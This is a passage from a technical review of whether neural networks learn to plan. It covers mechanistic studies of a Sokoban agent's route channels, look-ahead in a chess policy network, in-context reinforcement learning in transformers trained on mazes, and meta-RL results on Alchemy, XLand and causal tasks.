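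The probe for the agent's own path had much weaker effects, 7.1% and 20.7% on the same two measures, whereas in Bush's experiments the agent's path was the easier one to redirect. The tests differ a good deal, since Bush and colleagues chose levels with two workable routes and altered many squares throughout the episode, while Taufeeque's group altered one decision at a time on ordinary hard levels. In hard Sokoban the pushes matter most, and they mostly determine the walking in between.

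Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points per step in their version of the game. Most of the circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is still poor, and the plan improves about 60% faster per step during them than at comparable moments. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. In newly trained networks that lost fewer points for waiting than for walking, waiting replaced many of the circles, so training on reward had apparently taught the networks to take extra time to plan.

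The two groups disagreed about search. Taufeeque's group defined it much as Demski does, as choosing among several plans by their predicted outcomes. They looked for a stored value for each plan and didn't find one. The number of thinking steps a level needed also didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves a plan step by step without comparing it with others.

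### How the routes grow

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) largely settled this in a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by examining the weights. They found that they could read the plan without a probe. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid covering the board. Many channels stand for a direction, so a high value at some square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carry parts of routes. Clearing what those 59 had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also cleared 37 route channels chosen at random, which cut the share by 41.3%.

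A route forms in roughly this way:

- The encoder marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
- Filters in the memory layers extend these marks. If "right" is active at one square, a filter activates "right" at the next square to the right. Others work backwards from the targets, and weaker ones let a route turn a corner.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same filters carry these back along a route that runs into an obstacle, and so erase it.
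- Where two routes for a box compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square until the stronger one wins.

Bush and colleagues had already inferred from their pictures that routes grow from both ends, and that several grow at once. This suits Sokoban because routes there have obvious starting points at both ends. A route of 12 squares needs only about six rounds of growth if the two halves meet in the middle.

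The filters encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a world model. Competition between directions also causes the network to settle on one route. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, on a board with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. This experiment provides evidence that the network holds several plans at once, which the 2024 analysis had not found.

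The agent evaluates routes by their consequences in one respect, since a route that hits a wall loses support all the way back to its start. But it doesn't add up rewards. A route's strength doesn't fall with its length, even though each step lowers the score. Short routes usually win because they connect first, and the researchers were able to exploit this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. This might also explain why Bush's agent ignored a newly opened shortcut on two boards, as an established route would already be suppressing its rivals.

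This comparison is cruder than MuZero's, which averages predicted rewards over a tree. It still seems fair to call it search in Demski's sense, because the network generates alternatives and removes the ones that fail before it acts. Taufeeque and colleagues also present the network as a working example of a mesa-optimiser, with an internal measure of value that differs slightly, and harmlessly, from the reward it trained on. Much of that argument depends on treating the strength of a route as a kind of value, and they admit that the two correspond only loosely.

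Their account is also incomplete. They couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, and they analyzed only one network in detail, although they found the same kinds of filters and competition in four others. But the account does make predictions that work. The network trained only on ten-by-ten boards, where routes are short. When they multiplied the strength of the extending filters by 1.4, so that longer routes would hold together, the network solved a 40-by-40 level.

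### Look-ahead in a chess network

Research on chess helps show whether these findings are specific to Sokoban. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only its policy network, which proposes a move directly from the position, without search. The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board much as a language model treats a word.

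The test positions were tactical puzzles with a single best line, which a player can hardly solve without considering later moves. In these positions, the activations at squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Some of its attention heads, which move information between squares, carried it from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network had found the right line, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

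*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though its look-ahead varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails there or works but is overridden. It reports that look-ahead works, but learned priors, meaning general preferences for certain kinds of move, override it. If this is right, a network can contain a working look-ahead mechanism and still play a move that the mechanism doesn't support.

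The chess and Sokoban studies both show that a network can represent later moves and use them to choose the present one without running a search algorithm. The chess evidence is narrower because Jenner and colleagues selected positions in which look-ahead was likely and, as Bush and colleagues point out, didn't test for planning more broadly. Leela's policy network, like AlphaZero's, learned from games in which a hand-written tree search had helped to pick the moves. The DRC learned from reward alone, so it is the better example of planning that arose without a hand-coded planner.

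### How much did the architecture supply?

Guez and colleagues call their network general, with only "weak but common" built-in assumptions. These assumptions suit Sokoban very well, because a push has the same effect everywhere on the board and changes only neighbouring squares. One learned filter for "a box pushed right moves one square right" therefore applies to the whole board at once, and each further tick can extend the route.

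The LSTM with no grid in its memory solved only 74% of the easy levels, even though it had about as many weights as the DRC and the same three layers and three ticks. So recurrence and repeated computation weren't enough by themselves.

The ticks seem to matter less than the grid. A DRC with nine layers and one tick learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended up about as good, and it did better on medium levels (94% against 91.5%). Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in that version too. This makes sense because nine layers in a row can extend a route much as three layers can in three ticks, and the memory still carries the result to the next move.

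They also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has no memory and must compute each move from scratch. Taufeeque's group likewise found a plan with causal effects in a ResNet, though their other main findings did not carry over to it. The ResNet in Guez's experiments had 53 million weights, about 26 times as many as the DRC, but failed on four times as many levels. Memory and repetition therefore seem to make planning more efficient, but don't seem to be required for it.

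All of these results still involve a grid, because a ResNet is convolutional too. Bush and colleagues have some evidence from a second game, Mini PacMan, but they call their probing results there preliminary, and that game is also played on a grid. Leela's transformer isn't convolutional and can link distant squares directly, but it still has a separate position for each square of the board, and its training benefited from search. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment".

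The designers gave the network a memory with the same layout as the problem, but they did not write the search procedure. Training produced a rule for updating the memory that amounts to search. Learning to search might be much harder for a similar network when the problem has no map for its memory to match, as in a negotiation or a chemistry experiment.

### New levels under old rules

This training resembles meta-learning in that each Sokoban level is new to the agent. But the levels differ only in their layout, which the agent sees in full from the first step, so it has nothing to find out by acting. Its hidden state holds a partly finished plan, whereas in the bandit experiments the hidden state accumulated evidence about an unknown task.

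As far as Taufeeque and colleagues could trace, the network encodes the rule that a push moves a box by one square in the filters that extend routes, whose weights stay fixed after training. If boxes began to slide until they hit something, the filters would presumably still extend routes one square at a time, and the agent would keep planning for the old game. A network might learn to notice the change and adjust, but the outer loop would have to reward this by varying the rules in training. These experiments varied only the positions of walls, boxes and targets, so they are evidence that a network can learn to plan under familiar rules, but they don't show whether it can work out unfamiliar ones and plan with them.

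## What does a transformer learn when trained to solve new mazes?

A Sokoban player sees the whole board from the first step, but in many mazes the agent has to move around to find out which places connect. To plan in such a maze, a network has to build a model of it in the inner loop, from its own experience. When a transformer does this using the past moves and rewards in its context, researchers call it in-context reinforcement learning.

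A transformer can learn to solve new mazes from reward, as the recurrent networks of 2016 did, or by imitation. The two main ways to train it by imitation differ in what the transformer copies.

### Copying another algorithm's progress

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks separately, starting from scratch each time. They saved everything it did, from its first clumsy runs to its last good ones, and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. If $h_{t-1}$ is that history of observations, actions and rewards, and $o_t$ is the current observation, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

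$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

over all the saved histories.

The algorithm keeps improving in these histories. To predict the algorithm's next action, the transformer must infer how good the policy has become and what a slightly better one would do. On a new task, the transformer receives its own history as input and improves in the same way, with its weights fixed. The context had to cover two to four runs for this to work well. A transformer trained only on expert runs, which contain no improvement to copy, failed to learn new tasks in most settings.

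One test used a dark room of nine by nine squares, where the agent must find a key and then open a door, given its own coordinates but not theirs. The transformer trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions, and its performance was close to optimal on a test set of mostly new ones. It also needed less experience than the algorithm it had copied, partly because of how Laskin and colleagues prepared the data. In one experiment, they kept only every tenth run of each history, so learning in the training data was ten times as fast as it had really been.

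The algorithms copied in the dark rooms were model-free, so no planner contributed to the data. But success there is weak evidence of planning, because the rooms are empty and an agent that knows its own coordinates and the goal's can walk straight to the goal. Copying can also pass on the source algorithm's mistakes. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to put a hand-written Monte Carlo tree search on top of a transformer. The transformer then only has to suggest actions and predict their results.

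### Predicting the best move

In decision pretraining, the transformer copies the right answers instead of a learning process. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proceed as follows:

1. Sample a task, such as a maze with food somewhere in it.
2. Collect a set $D$ of experiences from that task. Each one records a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The actions can be random.
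3. Pick another state $s$ from the same task, the query.
4. Look up the best action at $s$ under an optimal policy for that task.
5. Train the transformer to predict that action from $D$ and $s$.

In a new task, the transformer can work from experiences that somebody else collected, or start with none and add its own.

The fourth step adds planning knowledge through the data, as when Andreas and colleagues trained a network to imitate an optimal planner. Whoever labels the foot of the T-maze "up" must already have worked out the route. The transformer is given only these labels, and it has to find a way to produce the moves a planner would choose in mazes for which it has no labels.

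The labels don't have to come from a planner. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a separate model-free agent for 1,000 runs in each of 80 dark rooms and used the agents' actions as labels. A transformer trained on these labels did about as well as one trained on optimal labels. The agents still had to solve every training task beforehand, by trial and error.

In 20 dark rooms with unfamiliar goals, the transformer earned a reward of 61.5 when given random experience that had averaged 1.1. A transformer trained by algorithm distillation did worse with the same data. Its training had taught it to improve somewhat on the behavior in its context, but not necessarily to find the best possible behavior.

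The ideal result of this training follows from the same argument as the coin predictor. If $\pi^*_\tau$ is the optimal policy for task $\tau$, the best prediction is

$$P(a \mid s, D) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\, \pi^*_\tau(a \mid s)$$

At the junction of the T-maze, this gives left and right a probability of 1/2 each before the agent has any experience, and gives right a probability of 1 once the agent has found the left arm empty. An agent that samples its moves from these probabilities is using Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues prove that the equivalence also holds for longer tasks if the training procedure is slightly modified and the network fits its training data perfectly. Such a network would share Thompson sampling's weakness of never pulling the informative arm in the bandit with eleven arms.

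### Two kinds of maze

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, used decision pretraining to study what a small, three-layer transformer computes in an unfamiliar maze. Each remembered experience took up one position, or token, in the context, and the query came last.

One set of tasks used open five-by-five grids with a reward on one square. The other used mazes that branch like a family tree, with up to seven levels and 127 places, and the reward at the end of a branch. In these mazes, the agent could stay put, return to the parent, or move to the left or right child. It trained on trees with some branches missing and was tested on a complete tree.

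For each place, the agent receives a list of ten random numbers instead of coordinates. The lists change with every task, so the network can't recognise a place from training. It has to work out the layout from a record of mostly random wandering, up to 200 steps long in the training grids and 800 in the training trees.

In the grids, the transformer earned nearly the maximum return after a single reward in its context, even when it started at least six steps from the goal. In the trees, it needed a few rewards. Fang and Rajan compared it with two versions of Q-learning, a standard model-free method, trained on the same experiences until they stopped improving. Both did worse overall than the transformer. In the trees, the version with a simple table of values did about as well as the transformer from places the agent had visited before finding any reward, but worse from places it had visited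 only after the last reward, because the recorded experiences contained no path from those places to the reward. The transformer did better there apparently because it had learned that moves can be reversed.

The transformer also took shortcuts. When the experiences contained only a roundabout route to the reward, it took the shortest route in over 60% of tests, often through squares it had never visited. An agent moving at random would do so in 2% of them. The transformer therefore can't simply have been replaying a remembered route, though the tests used only two arrangements of start, goal and route, each repeated with 100 sets of observations.

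### Looking for values and routes

A model-free agent should have a value for each state, so Fang and Rajan trained linear probes to read that value from the activations at the query. They defined the value as $\gamma^{d}$, where $d$ is the number of steps to the reward. In the grids, the probes worked well, but they worked even better when $d$ was the straight-line distance. The agent can't move diagonally, so a goal three squares up and three across is six steps away, but about 4.2 squares away in a straight line. Fang and Rajan take the better result with straight-line distance as a sign that the network represents geometry rather than the value of acting. In the trees, the probes recovered values only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too short a distance to guide the agent through the maze.

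They then looked for evidence that the network plans a route. They reasoned that a network planning a route would have to draw on the steps between the agent and the goal when it makes its decision. To check whether it did, they used an attribution method, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Experiences near the agent and near the goal scored high, and those in between scored close to zero.

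The attribution scores measure only the influence of the recorded actions, because the method compares the real input with a baseline of the same experiences with the actions blanked out. The scores could therefore miss an experience halfway along the route that matters because it shows that two places are connected, whichever action joined them.

The intervention is stronger evidence. Fang and Rajan stopped the query from attending to any memory involving a given place on the route, one place at a time. Blocking places in the middle of the route made almost no difference in either kind of maze. In the grids, blocking places near the agent or the goal impaired the choice, but only in the second layer. They blocked one layer at a time, so the test could miss a step that the query can read in more than one layer. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a network that traces the route when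 it chooses a move.

### A map and a marked trail

In the grids, the network seems to build a map. With only one experience in the context, the activations for different squares form no pattern. As experience accumulates, their arrangement comes to resemble the grid, and the same square has similar activations in different tasks even though it looks different in each. By the second layer, a probe can read the agent's position to within about a square, as well as the direction of the goal. The network then picks a move in roughly that direction.

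In the first layer, memories mostly attend to others from nearby squares, and in the second layer they attend more widely. Fang and Rajan infer from this that the network forms its map by first joining neighbouring steps and then building the larger layout.

The network's preference for straight-line geometry may come partly from its inputs, because Fang and Rajan gave squares that were close in straight-line distance similar lists of numbers. They repeated some of the analysis without this similarity, but mainly in the trees. They found much the same patterns, though the layout was less clear.

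In the tree mazes, the best move from almost everywhere is back towards the root. The exceptions are the six places on the path from the root to the reward where the agent has to turn left or right. The network relies on this. It goes back to the parent by default, so it mainly has to recognise those six places and pick the correct turn at each.

The transformer appears to do this by tagging its memories. Separate probes can decode from a memory's activations whether the remembered step lies on the path from the root to the reward, and which action would reverse the step. When the network makes a choice, its last layer needs only the memories that involve the agent's current place. The choice didn't change when Fang and Rajan let the query attend only to those of steps on the path, in either direction, but it got worse when they allowed only memories of steps off the path.

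The stored reverse action is useful because a memory can take in information only from earlier memories. A step the agent took before it first found the reward therefore can't be tagged as leading there. The agent's steps back out of the branch come after it finds the reward, so they can be tagged, and reversing them gives the turns that lead back to it.

### Planning before the question arrives

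Fang and Rajan conclude that the network uses neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. They contrast this with earlier claims, based partly on the two-step task, that meta-trained networks plan. Those networks were recurrent and learned from reward, so a result about a transformer trained on optimal labels can't directly refute the claims. It does show that behavior can be misleading, since an agent that takes new shortcuts after one reward looks much like a planner.

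The argument that the network does not plan in the grids is convincing. The network compares two positions and moves towards the goal, without predicting what it will meet on the way. This works because the grids have no inner walls, and would presumably fail if a wall blocked the direct path. The map is still a simple world model, built from experience within the task, so the network has part of what model-based reasoning requires.

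The trees are harder to classify. To tag a step four moves from the reward, the network has to link it to the reward through each step in between. The probes became accurate first for memories close to the reward and for those farthest from it, then for those in between. Fang and Rajan describe this as stitching steps together backwards from the goal, a procedure that a programmer would probably call a backward search.

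Their tests count only what happens at the query as decision time, so they exclude this work. The network's design also favors computing in advance. The memories can't attend to the query, so whatever they compute has to be useful from any starting point. The tags are therefore a form of background planning, like Dyna's, except that the network stores the results in its memories' activations instead of in a policy.

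This doesn't meet Bush and colleagues' definition of decision-time planning, since nothing suggests that the network compares routes when it acts. The tree mazes wouldn't reveal such comparisons anyway, because a tree has only one direct route between any two places. Mazes with loops would be a better test, as would withholding the reward's location until the query. If the location were withheld, the network could prepare a map in advance but would have to work out the route when asked.

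The main analysis also covers only one network for each kind of maze, the best of those trained from five random initializations. The others may have learned different solutions. A six-layer version showed a similar attribution pattern in the tree mazes, which is somewhat reassuring. But a maze of 127 places with one reward is very small, and going back by default would work poorly in an environment as large as a city.

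### New streets and changing goals

An earlier DeepMind study, *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues, 2020), placed an agent in an unfamiliar environment for a fixed number of steps. The agent received a new goal each time it reached the previous one, and was rewarded for every goal it reached. The connections between places stayed the same throughout, so the agent could learn them while pursuing early goals and use them to plan routes to later ones.

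The simplest environment was a four-by-four grid of symbols. The agent saw only the symbol it was on and the symbol it had to reach. Older agents with memory did about as well as a strategy of exploring efficiently on each task and then forgetting everything. That strategy is a useful baseline because an agent has to reuse what it has learned about the layout to beat it.

Ritter and colleagues thought that the older agents remembered enough but couldn't do enough with it. Their Episodic Planning Network stores each step as a memory and attaches the current goal to every memory. It then applies the same self-attention operation, the kind that transformers use, several times:

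$$B_{i+1} = f\bigl(B_i + \phi(B_i)\bigr)$$

Here $B_i$ is the set of memories after $i$ rounds, $\phi$ passes information between memories, and $f$ is a small network applied to each memory. The agent's current location enters the computation only after the last round. In the T-maze, one round could update a memory of stepping right from the junction to include the fact that the next square leads to food. The next round could pass this information to a memory of stepping up to the junction.

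The harder test used photographs from Google Street View. Each episode took place in a new neighbourhood with five intersections, and the agent saw one picture of its location and one of its destination.

| Agent | Goals reached per episode |
|---|---|
| Episodic Planning Network | 28.7 |
| Best older agent with episodic memory | 14.5 |
| LSTM | 10.0 |

In the last third of each episode, when it had mostly finished exploring, the network reached 88% as many goals as a program that was given the map and always took the shortest route. Its performance fell only slightly in neighbourhoods with seven or nine intersections. These figures come from the best runs in a large search over settings. The "held-out city" used for testing was the south-east quarter of Paris, and the training regions included the other three quarters. The network hadn't trained on the test streets, but their surroundings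 may have resembled those it had trained on.

Ritter and colleagues examined what the repeated rounds did by freezing the trained network and training a decoder to read the distance between a place and the goal. After one round, the decoder worked only for places near the goal. It worked farther out with each additional round, up to six, although the network had trained with four. They call the computation "value iteration-like" because value iteration also spreads values outward from the goal, one sweep at a time.

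The comparison seems reasonable, but the evidence for it is mostly about what the agent represents. The decoder was a small network with more capacity than a linear probe, so it may have computed some of the distance information itself. Ritter and colleagues didn't test whether altering the represented distances changed the agent's route. They found that agents with more rounds performed better, which suggests that the repetition contributes to the choice of route.

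Unlike the transformer in the tree mazes, this network repeats its computation at every step with the current goal, so it doesn't keep following an old trail when the goal changes. It also learned from reward through a model-free algorithm, without optimal moves to copy. Of the experiments on unfamiliar mazes described here, it is probably the best evidence that meta-learning can produce something close to planning. The network learned its own rule for updating its memories, but the designers had it apply that rule in repeated rounds to support planning. They also withheld the agent's location until the end, hoping the network would compute distances from everywhere.

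### What transformers can compute and what training finds

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) gives a general theory of training transformers by imitation, with decision pretraining as a special case. It also constructs weights that let a transformer run several known algorithms on the experiences in its context. One of these, UCB-VI, plans by estimating a model from experience and running value iteration on it. A proof that such weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, object that the construction is overly complicated and that there is no evidence that training could produce it.

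Simpler constructions exist for model-free learning. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, study one layer of linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out the usual step of turning attention scores into proportions. The context holds $n$ remembered steps and a list of numbers $w$ from which the agent estimates values. If $\phi_i$ describes the state and action at step $i$, the estimated value is $w^\top \phi_i$. With the right weights, the attention score for each memory equals the error in that estimate:

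$$\delta_i = r_{i+1} + \gamma\, w^\top \phi_{i+1} - w^\top \phi_i$$

The layer multiplies each $\phi_i$ by its error, averages the results and adds them to $w$ with a step size $\alpha$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \delta_i\, \phi_i$$

This is exactly the update rule of SARSA, a standard model-free method. Liang and Lai prove a similar result for actor-critic learning. In both cases the layer only outputs the new numbers, and a separate program uses them to choose actions and collect the next experiences.

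Repeating such an update spreads information backwards along a route. Suppose the context holds one successful run through the T-maze, all values start at 0, $\gamma = 1$, and the step size is such that each update replaces the old estimate:

| Updates | Start | Junction | Square beside the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 10 |
| 2 | −2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

After three updates the values are correct for that route. A transformer could repeat the update across several layers, or by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, prove that a single linear layer can do the latter. Each step it writes is one more update, and the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step until it reaches a floor that depends on how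 much experience is in the context. This procedure only evaluates a fixed policy, so although it looks a little like value iteration, it never compares the right arm with the left.

Results about training are more limited. Wang and colleagues prove that weights which carry out such updates are among those that minimise the training loss when the network is trained to predict values. Xie and colleagues prove the same for the version that writes down its steps. Training could therefore end at these weights, end at others that do equally well, or stop before reaching any of them. Liang and Lai prove that training converges to the right weights if it starts close enough to them and the tasks are varied enough. In their procedure, the network learns to match the correct SARSA updates, which a teacher computes, so the algorithm is already in the training data.

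None of these proofs covers a network like the one Fang and Rajan trained, which had three layers of ordinary attention and optimal moves as labels. That network could presumably represent some version of these updates too. But the values Fang and Rajan could read in the trees faded within two or three steps of the reward, so the network seems to have learned the trail of tags instead.

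## How well does learned planning transfer, and when do built-in planners win?

The layouts and goals of the mazes and Sokoban levels changed between tasks, but a move always had the same kind of effect. Planning is harder when the agent also has to find out what its actions do. Jane Wang, who led the 2016 bandit experiments at DeepMind, later helped build a game that tests this by making the agent discover the effects of potions. Standard meta-RL agents did little better than a player using potions at random.

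### A new chemistry in every game

*Alchemy* (Wang, King et al., 2021) describes a video game in which the player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable, then drops them into a cauldron to collect their points. Each stone is worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points, shown by a marker on it. An episode has ten trials of one minute, each with three new stones and twelve new potions. The effects of the potion colours, called the "chemistry", stay the same throughout an episode but change in the next. There are 167,424 possible chemistries.

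All of them follow the same rules. The eight stones that can occur in an episode correspond to the corners of a cube, and potions move a stone along the cube's edges. Each potion colour moves stones in only one direction. The six colours form three fixed pairs with opposite effects, so green always undoes what red does.

A player who knows these rules can learn a lot from one experiment. If red moves a stone along one edge, it should do the same on the three parallel edges, and green should reverse all four, so a single dip predicts eight outcomes. There are 48 ways to match the three pairs to the cube's three directions and decide which colour goes which way. Three observed changes, one from each pair, are enough to tell them apart. (In some chemistries a few edges are missing, which makes the inference less certain.)

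Wang and colleagues wrote an "ideal observer", a program that tracks which chemistries are still possible and searches all its actions and their possible outcomes up to the end of the trial. It averaged 284.4 points. The better of the two trained agents, a transformer trained with the model-free method V-MPO, averaged 156.2. A simple program that dips a stone into random potions until the stone is worth 15 points averaged 145.7.

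The same kind of agent scored 155.4 in a symbolic version that lists the stones and potions and lets the agent choose each dip directly, so the difficulty wasn't in seeing the table or handling the stones. Unfamiliar chemistries can't explain the failure either, because the agent trained on a billion symbolic episodes and met each chemistry about 6,000 times on average.

The agent explored enough to reveal the chemistry fairly well, but it didn't use the information, and it went through as many potions in the last trial as in the first. Wang and colleagues also compared its choices with those of two hand-written policies, only one of which took into account that potions come in opposite pairs. The agent's choices fitted the other policy better.

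They then tried to find out what was missing. When they gave the symbolic agent the ideal observer's list of possible chemistries as an extra input, its score rose sharply and it used fewer potions in later trials. They also tried training the network to report, as an added task, how many stones of each appearance and how many potions of each colour were present. Its score in the symbolic game then came close to the ideal observer's, without any extra information at test time.

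A network of this kind can therefore play Alchemy well without a built-in search, but training on reward alone didn't find the right weights. Similarly, Duan and colleagues' bandit network matched the Gittins method's score only when it trained by imitation. It isn't obvious why counting visible objects helps so much with hidden chemistry. Wang and colleagues present the counting as a way to enrich the network's internal representations, and in the full 3D game it worked best together with the extra inputs.

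### A learned model with a hand-written search

Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022), in *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, took the opposite approach to the symbolic game and built the planner in. Their system works in two stages:

1. A program plays a million episodes with random actions. A three-layer transformer learns to predict the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far in the episode.
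2. Before each move, a hand-written tree search, adapted from MuZero's, uses the transformer to imagine what different actions would lead to. Since the result of a dip may be uncertain, the search draws three possible results each time and grows a branch for each distinct one.

The transformer isn't given the chemistry, so it has to infer it from the episode to predict well. This part is meta-learning, and the network learns a world model in the inner loop. The search can also plan experiments, because each node in the tree represents a whole history, including the imagined steps. If an imagined dip changes a stone, the predictions further along that branch take the result into account. A dip that gives the agent useful information can then look worthwhile because of the points it leads to later.

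| Player | Search before each move | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Exhaustive, to the end of the trial | 284.4 |
| Learned model with tree search | 10,000 expansions | 251.5 |
| Learned model with tree search | 1,250 expansions | 207.1 |
| Learned model with tree search | 500 expansions | 161.8 |
| V-MPO agent | None | 155.4 |
| Random potions | None | 145.7 |
| Learned model with tree search | 100 expansions | 79.3 |

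Each expansion adds one node to the tree. With only 100 expansions, the planner does much worse than using potions at random, presumably because it has no learned policy or value function to fall back on. With 500 or more, it beats the V-MPO agent after training on a thousandth as many episodes.

Pinon and colleagues conclude that learning to learn "might need explicit modeling and then planning". Wang and colleagues' result on the counting task challenges this view, because their agent came close to the ideal observer without search. Both successful networks had to predict or report things about the game beyond its reward, while the V-MPO agent that failed did not. This may explain why they succeeded, but search also helped, since the planner's score rose steadily with the number of expansions while its model stayed the same.

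When Pinon and colleagues replaced the transformer used as the model's memory with a recurrent network, the part of the model's prediction error due to uncertainty about the chemistry rose from 0.066 to 0.11. A shorter 2023 version of the work reports that the recurrent network failed to fit the game's dynamics correctly.

Symbolic Alchemy suits a built-in planner because it has few actions, random play covers the game well enough to train an accurate model, and the test doesn't penalise slow decisions. Pinon and colleagues expect that a visual game would need a model of abstract states instead of pixels, and that other environments might need better data than random play. In Sokoban, by contrast, a network without a planner beat several that had planning built in.

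### Ten to the power of forty tasks

Two years after *Alchemy*, another DeepMind group, the Adaptive Agents Team (2023), had much more success with agents that had to discover how their world works. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes AdA, an agent trained in XLand 2.0, a generator of 3D worlds with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks.

Each task has a goal, a floor plan, some objects and a set of "production rules". For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The generator can show the agent all, some or none of these rules. If rules are hidden, the agent has to experiment, and a careless combination may use up an object it needs.

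A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory from one trial to the next, for up to six trials in training. Any improvement between trials during testing comes from the inner loop.

The team attributes AdA's adaptation to the variety of its tasks, its memory and its curriculum. The memory is a transformer, because a plain recurrent network could not adapt in these worlds, although similar networks had worked on bandits and small mazes. The curriculum is needed because most random tasks are far too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything. One version of the curriculum keeps an archive of the tasks where the agent's last trial suggests it has the most room to improve, and replaces them as the agent improves.

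AdA adapted to new, hand-written tasks about as quickly as trained human players. It also learned from first-person demonstrations. Its performance improved predictably with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set of training tasks.

The team describes AdA's exploration as "hypothesis-driven". This reasonably describes the behavior, but scores that improve over a few trials don't show that the agent represents hypotheses or compares plans. The test tasks also came from the same generator as the training tasks, and were new combinations of the same kinds of objects and rules.

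AdA has no search procedure. Its learning algorithm, Muesli, trains it on reward and also trains a separate component to predict rewards, values and the agent's own actions up to four steps ahead. Four steps is about half a second of play, far too short to cover a whole solution, so if AdA plans over a trial, it must have learned to do so elsewhere in the network. For the first four billion steps of training, AdA also copied a smaller agent that had learned by the same method, so no hand-written planner supplied the training data.

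We can't conclude from AdA that greater task variety alone fixed the problem in Alchemy, because AdA's developers changed the tasks, the curriculum and the training signal together, and tested it on different games. The largest version of AdA, from January 2023, had just over 500 million parameters. The team believed this was the largest network yet trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, but it is small compared with today's language models.

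### Seeing and doing

To find out what an action does, an agent has to distinguish between observing something and making it happen. Suppose A raises B. An agent that sees a high B should expect A to be high too. But if somebody sets B high by hand, B's value is no evidence about A. An agent that has only learned which things go together would expect a high A in both cases.

In 2019, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues tested this distinction in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*. They used a model-free method to train a recurrent network on many small causal systems, each with its own pattern of causes. In each episode, the agent first had a few steps to gather information. The experimenters then forced one variable to an unusual value, and the agent had to pick the other variable that would now have the highest value.

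Dasgupta and colleagues report that agents that could only observe variables still learned to draw some causal conclusions, and did better than correlations alone would allow. This is possible because patterns among several variables can rule out some causal arrangements. Agents that could set variables themselves did better still, most clearly when a hidden variable drove two others, A and B. In that case, A and B rise and fall together much as they would if A raised B, but setting A and watching B shows which explanation is right. Agents could also answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened in the same case if one variable had been different.

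These agents had to predict the effect of an intervention in a system they had just encountered, which is an important part of model-based reasoning. But they did not have to plan a sequence of actions to reach a goal, because each episode ended with a single choice. The systems were also small, so a network could have learned a compact set of responses to the patterns in its input.

### Known tasks and new ones

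The number of training tasks partly determines whether a network learns a general procedure or memorizes those tasks. Allan Raventós and colleagues studied this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) by training transformers to infer a linear rule from noisy examples in the context. Each task has a list of coefficients $w$, and each example pairs an input $x$ with an output $y$ equal to $w^\top x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

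If there are only $M$ training tasks, $w_1, \ldots, w_M$, the best prediction for those tasks comes from averaging their coefficients, with more weight on the ones that fit the examples:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \exp\!\left(-\lVert y - Xw_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \exp\!\left(-\lVert y - Xw_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}$$

Here $X$ and $y$ hold all the examples seen so far. This is latent-state inference with a list of $M$ known tasks. If the coefficients can instead take any values, drawn from a standard bell curve, the best estimate is ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

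$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

For example, suppose a network has trained only on lines through the origin with slopes of 1 and 3, and is then given points on a line with a slope of 5. The catalogue method settles on 3, the closest slope from training. Ridge regression gets close to 5 once it has enough points.

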